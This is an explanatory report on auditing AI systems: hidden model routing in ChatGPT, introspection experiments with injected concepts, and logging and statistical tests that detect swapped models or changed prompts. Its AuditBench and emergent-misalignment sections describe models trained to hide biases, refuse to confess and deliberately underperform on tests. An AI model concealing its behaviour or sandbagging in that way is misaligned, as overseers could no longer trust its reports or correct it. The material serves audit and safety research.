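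*Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) is a user's own account of 48 exchanges with ChatGPT. Technical data sent with some of the answers named the responding model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", which OpenAI had not documented. In one comparison, the model the user had selected handled "Distil that last reply for me", while the safety model handled "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" (Nexus was the user's name for the chatbot). Lex concluded that the router reacted to any personal or emotional tone, not only to distress. One user's conversations are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the two requests came at different points in the chat, but the data do show a switch in an exchange with no sign of distress.

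A user described the same thing in the OpenAI forum post *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*. The menu still showed GPT-4o, but some replies were labeled as written by GPT-5. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that users couldn't turn the switching off and that it wasn't very clear when it happened.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded on 28 September in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He described the switching as a test of a safety system for sensitive and emotional topics. He said the switching was temporary and happened message by message, and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked." OpenAI repeated the promise in its release notes on 3 October, when it changed which model received these conversations.

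The promise made asking the model the official way to learn about a hidden setting. Neither Lex nor the forum user describes asking ChatGPT which model was active, so their accounts don't show whether OpenAI kept the promise. To keep it, OpenAI would have had to write the right name into the context of every model the router could choose. In *ChatGPT 5 System Prompt A*, the GitHub user Zei33 posted a prompt, dated 27 September, as ChatGPT's. It contains such a line: "If you are asked what model you are, you should say GPT-5." It adds that the model is still GPT-5 even if the user tries to convince it otherwise. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the text. If the safety model had the same line, both models would have answered "GPT-5", and users couldn't have told them apart by asking.

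Even accurate labels could have misled users, because the router chose a model for each message separately. Suppose a user writes something sad, gets an oddly formal reply and asks which model is active. The question isn't sad, so the router may send it to the usual model, which correctly gives its own name. The user then reasonably concludes that the usual model also wrote the formal reply. Asking a chatbot about itself may also have been enough to cause the opposite switch, since one of the messages that Lex found had gone to the safety model was a question about how the language model's view differed from that of "Nexus".

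## Can a model report what training or steering has changed in it?

A provider can change a model's behaviour without adding anything to its context. Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, changes the model's weights. Steering changes its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, but not its weights. Neither change appears in a prompt, so users wouldn't know about it even if a company published its models' full contexts. For example, ChatGPT's references to goblins came from training, and the published part of the Nerdy prompt didn't mention goblins.

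A model has no text to copy when asked about a change made by training or steering. But the altered weights or activations help produce its answer, so they could in principle affect what it reports. Researchers test this by making a known change and asking the model about it.

### Concept injection

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted concepts in Anthropic's Claude models and asked whether they detected anything. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations just before it answered. Subtracting the average activations for the same request about other words left a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents bread:

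v(bread) = a(bread) − average of a(other words)

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In the injection trials, software added the vector at one of the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation, while the model read the question and wrote its answer:

h′ = h + αv

Here *h* stands for the original activations and α sets the strength of the injection.

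Another model graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent and say yes before naming the right concept. The order matters because a model steered towards bread tends to start writing about bread. It could then infer what had happened from its own text, as Gemini did with its elephant sentences in the temperature test.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength, and other Claude models succeeded less often. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Some unreleased variants, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusing requests, gave many false alarms.

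In one failed answer, the injected concept was the ocean, and the model denied any injection but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even the successful answers contain claims that nobody can check, such as descriptions of how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that these may be confabulated.

The wording of the question also mattered. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials with no injection and 42% with one. Only two of its 50 answers after an injection suggested it had detected the concept.

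### Words placed in the model's mouth

Developers can write the beginning of a model's answer for it, a technique known as prefilling. Lindsey used prefilling to test whether a model can tell its own words from someone else's. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that word, Opus 4.1 typically replied that it was an accident.

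In other trials, Lindsey injected the bread vector while the model read the original sentence. The model was then more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting the vector after the forced answer had no similar effect. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not only on whether the word suited the sentence.

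Opus 4.1 could often identify words that someone else had inserted into its response as not its own, but anyone able to alter its activations could also get it to claim those words. This makes the result less reassuring for an auditor.

### Signals missing from the answer

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations, so much of the work that followed used open models. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then stopped injecting them before asking the model about them. Any trace of a concept therefore had to come from the stored results of the model's earlier computation.

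When the researchers asked the model only whether they had injected a concept, the probability of a yes was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When they added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and summarised Lindsey's findings, the probability rose to 39.9% after an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also looked at what the model would have answered if its computation had stopped at an earlier layer. A difference between injected and normal trials emerged around layer 48 of 64, peaked around layers 58 to 62 and shrank sharply in the last few layers. A model can answer no even though its earlier layers carry evidence for yes, and a user who sees only the answer will miss that evidence.

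It isn't clear why the document helped. With a vaguer question, meaningless filler text of the same length produced the highest accuracy, 84%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Qwen did about as well when the prompt falsely said that the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, so it apparently couldn't distinguish fine-tuning from the change they had actually made.

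### Where the ability comes from

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the ability to direct preference optimisation, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one better than the other. The developers of OLMo-3.1-32B publish a copy of the model from each training stage, so the researchers could run the same test on all of them. The earliest copies often reported an injection whether or not there had been one. The copy from the direct preference optimisation stage was the first that could tell the difference.

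Detection seems to depend on the comparison within each pair. When the researchers repeated this training themselves, the detection rate was 14.4 points above the false-alarm rate, but it was 13.5 points below when they trained the model on the better answers alone.

In another open model, Gemma3-27B, they found features that push towards the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many other features that weaken these "no" features. Returning the "no" features to their normal levels during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. This is good evidence that the model's "yes" answers depend on its internal state, at least in this setting.

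Training to refuse requests appears to suppress these reports. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, the detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. Even so, they recommend using a model's reports only as supplementary evidence where safety is at stake. Most of the work concerns a single model, and nobody knows whether the same mechanism responds to changes outside the laboratory.

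### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's test with 821 concepts on two much larger open models. The table includes their results alongside the others, but it doesn't rank the models because the studies used different steering strengths and scoring rules.

| Model | Yes after an injection | Yes without one | Yes and right concept |
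|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Not given separately | 0 of 100 | About 20% |
| Qwen3-235B, best layers | 53.9% | 0 of 30 | 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layers | 31.7% | 0 of 50 | 12.9% |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 24.1% |
| Gemma3-27B before chat training | 39.5–41.7% | 42.3% | Not given |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, plain question | 0.3% | 0.2% | Tested separately |
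| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, with document | 39.9% | 0.8% | Tested separately |

The two large models reported an injection far more often than they could name the injected concept. When Qwen3-235B named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not what it is, and then guess. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues got a more favourable result by letting Qwen2.5-Coder-32B choose from a list of nine concepts. At its best, a late layer identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, but never identified "cats" or "bread".

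Some of the yes answers also come from a general tendency to agree while steered. At one setting, Qwen3-235B said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent trials, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes to the real question more often than to these, but false-alarm rates measured without steering don't capture this tendency. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that the tendency to agree explained the whole effect in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

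Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from an odd prompt. They injected nothing and instead told the model in ordinary text that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought, and they still couldn't separate the two cases when the researchers offered "textual manipulation" as a third possible answer. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images often made the opposite mistake, reporting an injected concept as something visible in the picture. When one of these models reports an injected thought, a user therefore can't tell whether the cause is steering, a strange system prompt or something else in the input.

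### A negative result on grammar

An injected concept is out of place, which may make it easier to detect than the model's ordinary knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested that knowledge in 21 open models without altering them. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave the two sentences:

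Δ = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English. If a model's answers draw on its own state, they should match its own Δ more closely than the Δ of a nearly identical model. The researchers could check this because the 21 models included copies that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The models usually identified the grammatical sentence by either method, so they understood the question. But the two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs (Cohen's κ was about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of nearly identical models. A second experiment, on predicting the next word, gave the same result.

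These findings don't contradict Lindsey's, since a model could detect a disturbance without being able to read its own normal state. This inability would seriously limit auditing, because a behaviour learned in training becomes part of the model's normal state.

### Behaviours learned in fine-tuning

Models can nevertheless describe some of what they have learned. Lindsey summarises a 2025 study in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. When asked how they decide between two lotteries, the models described themselves as risk-seeking. A model trained on examples of insecure code said, "The code I write is insecure". The training had demonstrated these behaviours without describing them.

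This ability doesn't need much training. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced it with a very small addition to a model's weights, but found that it was specific to each task.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether such reports stay accurate when a model is changed again. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Both kinds of training also make models harmful on unrelated topics. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. Both columns below run from 0 (harmless) to 1.

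| Fine-tuning | Measured harmfulness | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across all 15 models, including the originals, harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that a model's answers can give useful information about its safety. But the self-ratings ranked two groups of models in the wrong order. The retrained trivia models were slightly more harmful than the insecure-code models (0.43 against 0.39), yet their self-ratings were much lower (0.14 against 0.36).

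The subject of the training matters even more in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026), which tested six harmful versions of Qwen 2.5 32B. Each model read descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and chose the one it resembled. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or extreme-sports advice chose the misaligned AI in 96–100% of runs. Those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice chose the aligned AI in every run. Yet the legal and security versions gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on over 90% of test questions.

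Weckauff and colleagues point out that even the accurate reports may not involve self-examination. If training on bad advice teaches a model to play a malicious assistant, it may call itself malicious because such a character would. An auditor might still find that self-description useful, but the legal and security versions show that a model can learn the harmful behaviour without describing itself that way.

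### Models trained not to confess

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models that, unlike those above, had learned to hide their behaviour. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only praise to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. Many of the models readily confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, again in two ways, after which they rarely confessed.

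An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using ordinary chat alone, the agent made at least one correct guess in 35.5% of runs. Behaviours such as flattery were easy to find because they appear in normal answers, regardless of the model's self-reports.

The best outside method, which raised success to 58.0%, had a helper model write many passages of plain text for the tested model to continue outside the usual chat format. Another method, at 53.2%, had the tested model write the user's side of the conversation. This exposed the bias towards Anthropic because the users it wrote kept saying they worked there. Tools that read or changed activations did worse overall. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because they then reported faults they didn't have.

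The best methods worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing.

Researchers can also train models to report better. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that gets each model to describe its own behaviour. Two AuditBench models that had never disclosed their behaviour under direct questioning described it correctly in 22% and 26% of answers with an adapter attached. On the full benchmark, an investigator with an adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues put the next-best method at 53%, but the 58.0% that Sheshadri and colleagues report would reduce the lead to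 about one percentage point.

The adapter also produces false reports of hidden behaviour. With it attached, two models from a separate study that deliberately underperform on tests described doing so in 33.0% of their answers, but AuditBench models that hadn't been trained to underperform also described doing so in 15.8% of theirs. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) describes a newer adapter that roughly halves the rate of false reports and detected the hidden behaviour in all seven test cases. Both methods require access to the weights, so customers of a closed chat product can't use them.

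### What one report is worth

Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that someone has steered the model and asks it once. Let *p* be that prior probability, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. After a yes, the probability that someone has steered the model is

P(steered | yes) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

Opus 4.1's result gives a *d* of about 20%. Its false-alarm rate is less certain, because a model with a true rate of 3% would still get through 100 trials without a false alarm about 5% of the time. With *f* at 3%, the formula gives

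(0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.99) ≈ 6%

The table repeats the calculation with other rates, always starting from 1%.

| Rates used | *d* | *f* | Probability after a yes | Probability after a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, experiment explained | 20% | 3% | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| The same, if false alarms are much rarer | 20% | 0.1% | 66.9% | 0.8% |
| Opus 4.1, "anything unusual?" | 42% | 20% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
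| Gemma3-27B, refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 8.1% | 0.4% |

A yes could be strong evidence if false alarms are rare enough, but 100 trials are too few to establish that. The third row is probably closest to what a user would get, since few users would explain concept injection before asking. In that row, a yes raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%. A no makes little difference in any row. With the first row's rates, a user who had good reason for suspicion and started at 50% would reach 87% after a yes but would still be at 45% after a no.

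All these rates come from injections that researchers had tuned to be detectable, in models not trained to hide them. If training a model not to report injections lowered *d* to *f*, neither answer would give the user any information, and asking again wouldn't help.

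## Which logs and status displays show the settings in force?

A program can report a setting without relying on the model to introspect. Claude Code sends a reasoning effort level to Anthropic's servers with each request, so it can display the value it is about to send. A model asked for its effort level writes whatever answer its context and training make likely. The program's report doesn't depend on how the user words the question, and if it is wrong, a programmer can look for the bug.

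Displays can still mislead, as ChatGPT's "Extended" label did in January 2026, because software often shows the setting it requested rather than the one the server applied. OpenAI does report the applied value of at least one setting, the service tier, which affects speed and price. Developers can request a tier, and according to *Cancel a response*, a page of OpenAI's API reference, the record returned with the answer gives the tier OpenAI used, even if it differs from the request.

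### What comes back with an API answer

In OpenAI's Responses API, that record has 39 fields, including the time, the model's name, the developer's instructions, the tools, the temperature, the reasoning effort and the number of tokens used. No field covers text that OpenAI adds itself, so if a developer writes no instructions, the instructions field is empty even when OpenAI has added its own. After noticing GPT-5's hidden prompt, Willison asked for official documentation of everything that goes into the model.

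Anthropic returns less. The sample request in Anthropic's *Crear un mensaje*, the Spanish page of its API reference, contains a system prompt, a thinking setting and a tool. The returned record has 11 fields, none of which repeats these. A beta version adds two fields for changes to the context and gives a model name for each step of the request. The model names could reveal a fallback from one model to another.

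| Information | OpenAI, Responses API | Anthropic, beta API |
|---|---|---|
| Model name | Yes | Yes, also for each step |
| Developer's system prompt and tools | Yes | No |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | Yes | No |
| Material removed from the context | Withheld reasoning, and the rule for cutting long conversations | Edits, with the number of tokens cleared, and dropped reasoning |
| Text added by the provider | No | No |
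| Token counts | Yes | Yes |
| Configuration fingerprint | No | No |

Developers who save their own requests have little need for the provider to repeat them. But both companies now let developers store the earlier conversation on a server and send only the new message. Each saved request then contains only part of the context, so the developer has to keep all the linked requests and responses. OpenAI can also drop the oldest items from a conversation that is too long. Its record shows whether the developer allowed this, but not which items OpenAI dropped.

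Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints*, a specification for a common record format, requires fields for the model, instructions, tools and truncation. The instructions field may be empty, so a provider could comply without disclosing a hidden prompt.

A model's name may not identify an exact version either. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI changed the style and tone of GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API but kept the name. A log that recorded only the name would have the same entry before and after the change.

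OpenAI used to return a more specific indicator called the system fingerprint, a short code for the combination of model weights, infrastructure and other options behind an answer (OpenAI, 2023). In a forum post, *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer reported sending four requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and getting one code three times and a different code once. OpenAI was probably running two configurations side by side, so a new code didn't prove an update. OpenAI's *Get chat completion* now marks the fingerprint as deprecated, and the newer Responses API leaves it out.

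Token counts offer a rough check on hidden text. In Anthropic's API, the total input is the sum of new tokens, tokens written to a cache and tokens read from it. According to Anthropic's *Method*, a reference page for Ruby programmers, these counts don't match the visible text exactly, because the API converts each request into another format first. But a developer can send the same short question every day and compare the totals. If the total rises by 300 tokens overnight with the same model, the text around the question has probably grown. The check fails if the provider doesn't count its own additions, or replaces one line with another of the same length.

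### What ChatGPT shows its users

ChatGPT's displays mostly show users their own data. When an answer draws on personal context, a list called Sources may appear below it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the list can include past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected emails, and that users can open or correct some of these. OpenAI acknowledges that Sources may not show every factor that shaped an answer. A separate memory summary outlines what ChatGPT may use, but it can omit details that OpenAI considers less relevant or unsuitable.

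Even when memory is off or the chat is temporary, OpenAI may still use limited stored context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. Apart from that, a temporary chat set to "Unpersonalized" leaves out memories, custom instructions and plugins. A user who suspects that a memory is affecting an answer can ask the same question there and compare the answers. Any difference that persists over several attempts probably comes from the personal context, since the product's own instructions should be much the same in both chats.

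Shared links to a conversation don't include the memory sources, so an outsider asked to examine a strange answer can't see the list of what shaped it.

The model menu is also an incomplete guide to the settings in force, as the safety router showed in 2025. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, from 26 October 2026 some Plus and Pro subscribers may see GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort in the default presets of ChatGPT Work, while others see GPT-6.1 Sol at light effort. Two colleagues who both report using "the default" may therefore be comparing different models.

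### Claude Code in spring 2026

Better records would have helped in the spring of 2026, when Claude Code users complained for weeks that the product had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes. The last column of the table below lists the record that would have exposed each change.

| Change | In force | Models affected | Useful record |
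|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Effort level for each answer |
| Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn, once a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Tokens removed and tokens read from the cache, for each turn |
| Word limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Version of the system prompt for each answer |

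Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't tell the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests didn't reproduce the problems. Two of the changes were in force together from 26 March to 7 April. They affected different groups of users, so the complaints looked inconsistent.

Anthropic deliberately lowered the effort setting to medium and explained the change in a dialog box. High effort sometimes made the program think for so long that it seemed frozen, while medium was much faster and only slightly less capable in Anthropic's tests. When users complained, the company added notices at startup and a selector for the effort level, but most people stayed on medium. Displaying the setting was therefore not enough to make people connect it with the answers they disliked. If each complaint had included the effort level, which the software already sent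 with every request, Anthropic could have sorted the complaints by setting.

A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the context, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also cache earlier computation, but the cache expires when a session is idle. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, so that less would have to be recomputed. Instead, the software cleared it on every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users noticed that it was forgetful and repeated itself.

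The bug got through human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested public versions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

The token counts contained a clue to the bug, because requests kept missing the cache after an idle hour. The first request has to miss, but the following ones should read from the cache. Anthropic believes these misses also explain separate complaints that usage limits were running out too fast. A turn-by-turn log of cached tokens would have linked the forgetfulness to the heavy usage and shown that both started after a break.

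The third change was an addition to the system prompt that included the instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Anthropic had tested it internally for several weeks and found no harm. The company later ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt, and one of them showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The addition was released on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone who switched models that day couldn't separate the effects of the model and the prompt. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 could have isolated the prompt's effect if they had known that the unpublished prompt had changed.

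Anthropic promised to test every prompt change more widely, make those changes easier to review and audit internally, and have more staff use the public version. It also opened an account on X to explain product decisions. These steps should catch more faults before release, but none gives users a record of the configuration behind a particular answer.

### What a record needs to contain

An audit trail is a dated record from which someone can later reconstruct which configuration produced which answer. Suppose a travel insurer runs a chatbot. On 3 March a customer asks whether the policy covers a missed connection, and the chatbot replies that it does if the delay was longer than four hours. On 10 March another customer asks the same question and the chatbot just says yes. The insurer's records for the two answers might look like this:

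| Field | 3 March | 10 March |
|---|---|---|
| Request and time | r-1041, 09:14 UTC | r-2977, 09:20 UTC |
| Software version | 5.2.0 | 5.2.0 |
| Model requested | travel-default | travel-default |
| Model that answered | Dated version of 15 January | Dated version of 15 January |
| Routing decision | No switch | No switch |
| Server configuration | c12 | c12 |
| System prompt | Version 17, fingerprint 8c1f | Version 18, fingerprint e09b |
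| Values filled in | Date: 3 March | Date: 10 March |
| Inserted instructions | None | None |
| Tool descriptions | Fingerprint 41d7 | Fingerprint 41d7 |
| Memory | None | None |
| Retrieved text | Policy page, fingerprint 77aa | Policy page, fingerprint 77aa |
| Temperature and effort | 0.7, medium | 0.7, medium |
| Tokens removed from context | 0 | 0 |
| Output filter | Passed | Passed |
| Conversation | Stored separately | Stored separately |

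Only the date and the system prompt differ. A second log records changes to the prompt: "Version 18, 9 March, 16:02. Edited by the support team, approved by the product manager. Added: answer in under 15 words." xAI's public commit history is a change log for one set of prompt files, although it did not include the older text that the software pulled in.

The records show that the new line may have caused the shorter answer, but they don't prove it, because the same configuration can produce both replies at a temperature of 0.7. The insurer should therefore ask the question perhaps 50 times under each version, with everything else fixed. If the four-hour condition appears in 48 answers under version 17 and 11 under version 18, the prompt change almost certainly caused the difference. The insurer can run this test only while the old model is available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other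 models from ChatGPT in February 2026, so even someone with a complete record of an answer from one of them can't rerun the question there.

The fingerprints in the table are shortened. A common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 64 characters, and changing one comma produces a completely different result. One fingerprint for the whole context would be nearly useless for comparison, because the date and the customer's words keep changing. Separate fingerprints for each part show which part changed.

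Fingerprints also save space. Saving a system prompt of 100,000 characters, about the size of the one for Claude Opus 4.6, with each of a million answers would take up roughly 100 gigabytes, while a million fingerprints would take up 64 megabytes. But nobody can turn a fingerprint back into text, so the company also has to keep one copy of every version of the prompt.

### What the logging conventions record by default

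Many companies don't design their own logs. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for recording what software does, and its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. A span is the record of one operation, such as one request to a model. In April 2026 the conventions were still in development, and they sorted the fields by how strongly each was recommended.

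| Level | Fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, provider |
| Required if available | Model requested, conversation identifier |
| Recommended | Model that answered, temperature, token counts |
| Opt-in | System instructions, messages, tool definitions |

So by default, a program that follows the conventions doesn't record instructions, inputs or outputs. The insurer's chatbot could log its temperature setting for every answer without recording the new line in its prompt.

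Opting in wouldn't capture everything either. These spans describe a request as the program sends it, so they can't include text that OpenAI or Anthropic adds afterwards. The conventions also allow software to filter or shorten the instructions before saving them, so an auditor would need to know whether the saved text is the original.

OpenTelemetry later moved the conventions to a separate repository. The field list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, which dates from the move, includes an agent's version, a prompt's name and the number of reasoning tokens. It has no field for a prompt's version, the reasoning effort requested or a routing decision. Companies can add their own fields, but an auditor comparing several companies' logs can't count on finding them.

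### Complete logs and private conversations

OpenTelemetry gives good reasons for the default: storage costs, regulation, and the fact that the engineers who need operational data often shouldn't see what users write. For production systems that handle sensitive data, it recommends storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, and saving only a reference in the log. The April version still listed a common format for those references as future work.

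A company can avoid much of the conflict by treating the two parts of the context differently. System prompts, tool descriptions and standard inserted instructions are usually the same for thousands of people and contain nothing about any of them, so a company can keep every version indefinitely. Messages, memories and retrieved emails are private, and users may want them deleted. In the insurer's case, the auditor could find the cause without reading any more of either customer's conversation than the disputed question and answer.

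Memory is harder to deal with because it is private and part of the configuration. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If a user deletes a memory that distorted an answer, nobody may be able to reconstruct that answer two months later. Keeping only a fingerprint of the memory doesn't fully protect the user. If the memory is a short text such as "has diabetes", anyone with the fingerprint can compute fingerprints for a list of illnesses and look for a match. Users could keep the private part of the record themselves, but they would have to save it before they knew they would need it.

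### The provider writes the log

Whoever runs the server controls what every field in an API record says. A reseller that substitutes a cheaper model can put the expensive model's name in the model field as easily as in the system prompt. The provider's name in a log can also be wrong without any intent to deceive. OpenTelemetry cautions that it may differ from the actual provider, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them to other companies' models.

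The Claude Code report has the same weakness, because outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's internal logs. Its detail, including an embarrassing bug, does make it more believable. Anthropic states that the API was unaffected and that it never intentionally degrades its models. The wording of the second claim matters because Anthropic did choose a default that its own tests had shown to be slightly less capable, which gave users weaker answers without changing the model.

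Developers can partly protect themselves by saving each record when it arrives. If the provider later gives a different account, the saved copy will contradict it, and a signed receipt would stop the provider from denying that it issued the record. Neither helps if the entry was false when the provider wrote it.

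## Can outside tests detect a changed model or a hidden prompt?

A provider can put a false model name in its records, but outsiders can check the name by comparing the service's answers with those of the named model. One answer is rarely enough, because a model usually answers the same question differently each time. Auditors therefore ask the service and a trusted reference version of the model the same questions many times. A two-sample test then estimates how likely two sets of answers from the same source would be to differ at least this much.

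The reference depends on what the auditor wants to know. It can be a copy on the auditor's own computer for an open-weight model, or the official API for a reseller of a closed model. To find out whether a service has changed, an auditor can use the service's own earlier answers. Those earlier answers are the only reference available for OpenAI's own API, because nobody outside the company has a separate copy of GPT-6.

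### A two-sample test by hand

The tests below mostly use a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here *y* and *y′* are two answers from the reference, *z* and *z′* are two from the service, *k* scores how similar two answers are, and E is the average over all such pairs. If both sources produce the same mix of answers, the three averages are equal and the MMD is 0.

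In a made-up example, an auditor asks the reference and the service for a cat's name four times each. The reference answers Luna, Luna, Luna, Milo, and the service answers Milo, Milo, Milo, Luna. Here *k* is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Two random draws from the reference's answers match with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, as do two from the service's. A draw from the reference matches a draw from the service with probability 0.375. The MMD is 0.625 + 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.5.

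A permutation test shows whether an MMD of 0.5 is unusually large. If the same model wrote all eight answers, it doesn't matter which four carry the label "service". The auditor therefore divides the eight answers into two groups of four in every possible way and computes the MMD each time.

| "Luna" in the first group | Number of ways | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 36 | 0 |
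| 3 | 16 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 70 divisions, 34 give an MMD of at least 0.5, so the p-value is 34/70, or about 0.49. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time. With 40 answers from each side in the same proportions, fewer than one division in 10,000 would give a gap this large, and the auditor could safely conclude that the sources differ. Real tests have too many divisions to try them all, so they use random shuffles.

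### Llama models in 2024

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to commercial model services. Long answers almost never match exactly, so its test, MET, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token or character. The simulations used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, with about ten answers per prompt. MET detected a typical alteration, such as storing the weights at lower precision to save money, 77.4% of the time. It could also detect fine-tuning on computer code, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

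In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released, and no single audit cost more than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though the sample answers suggest it was the same model with less varied output. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, and according to the paper the company learned of the work only when it became public.

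### Unofficial APIs

OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for many students. Resellers now supply both groups. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call services "shadow APIs" if they sell access to a named model without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals who didn't clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services.

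The researchers tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and reports which known model gives the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the closest match was not the advertised model.

| Sold as | Service | Closest match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B |
| GPT-4o mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B |
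| GPT-4o mini | A | GPT-4o |
| GPT-5 mini | H | GPT-5 |
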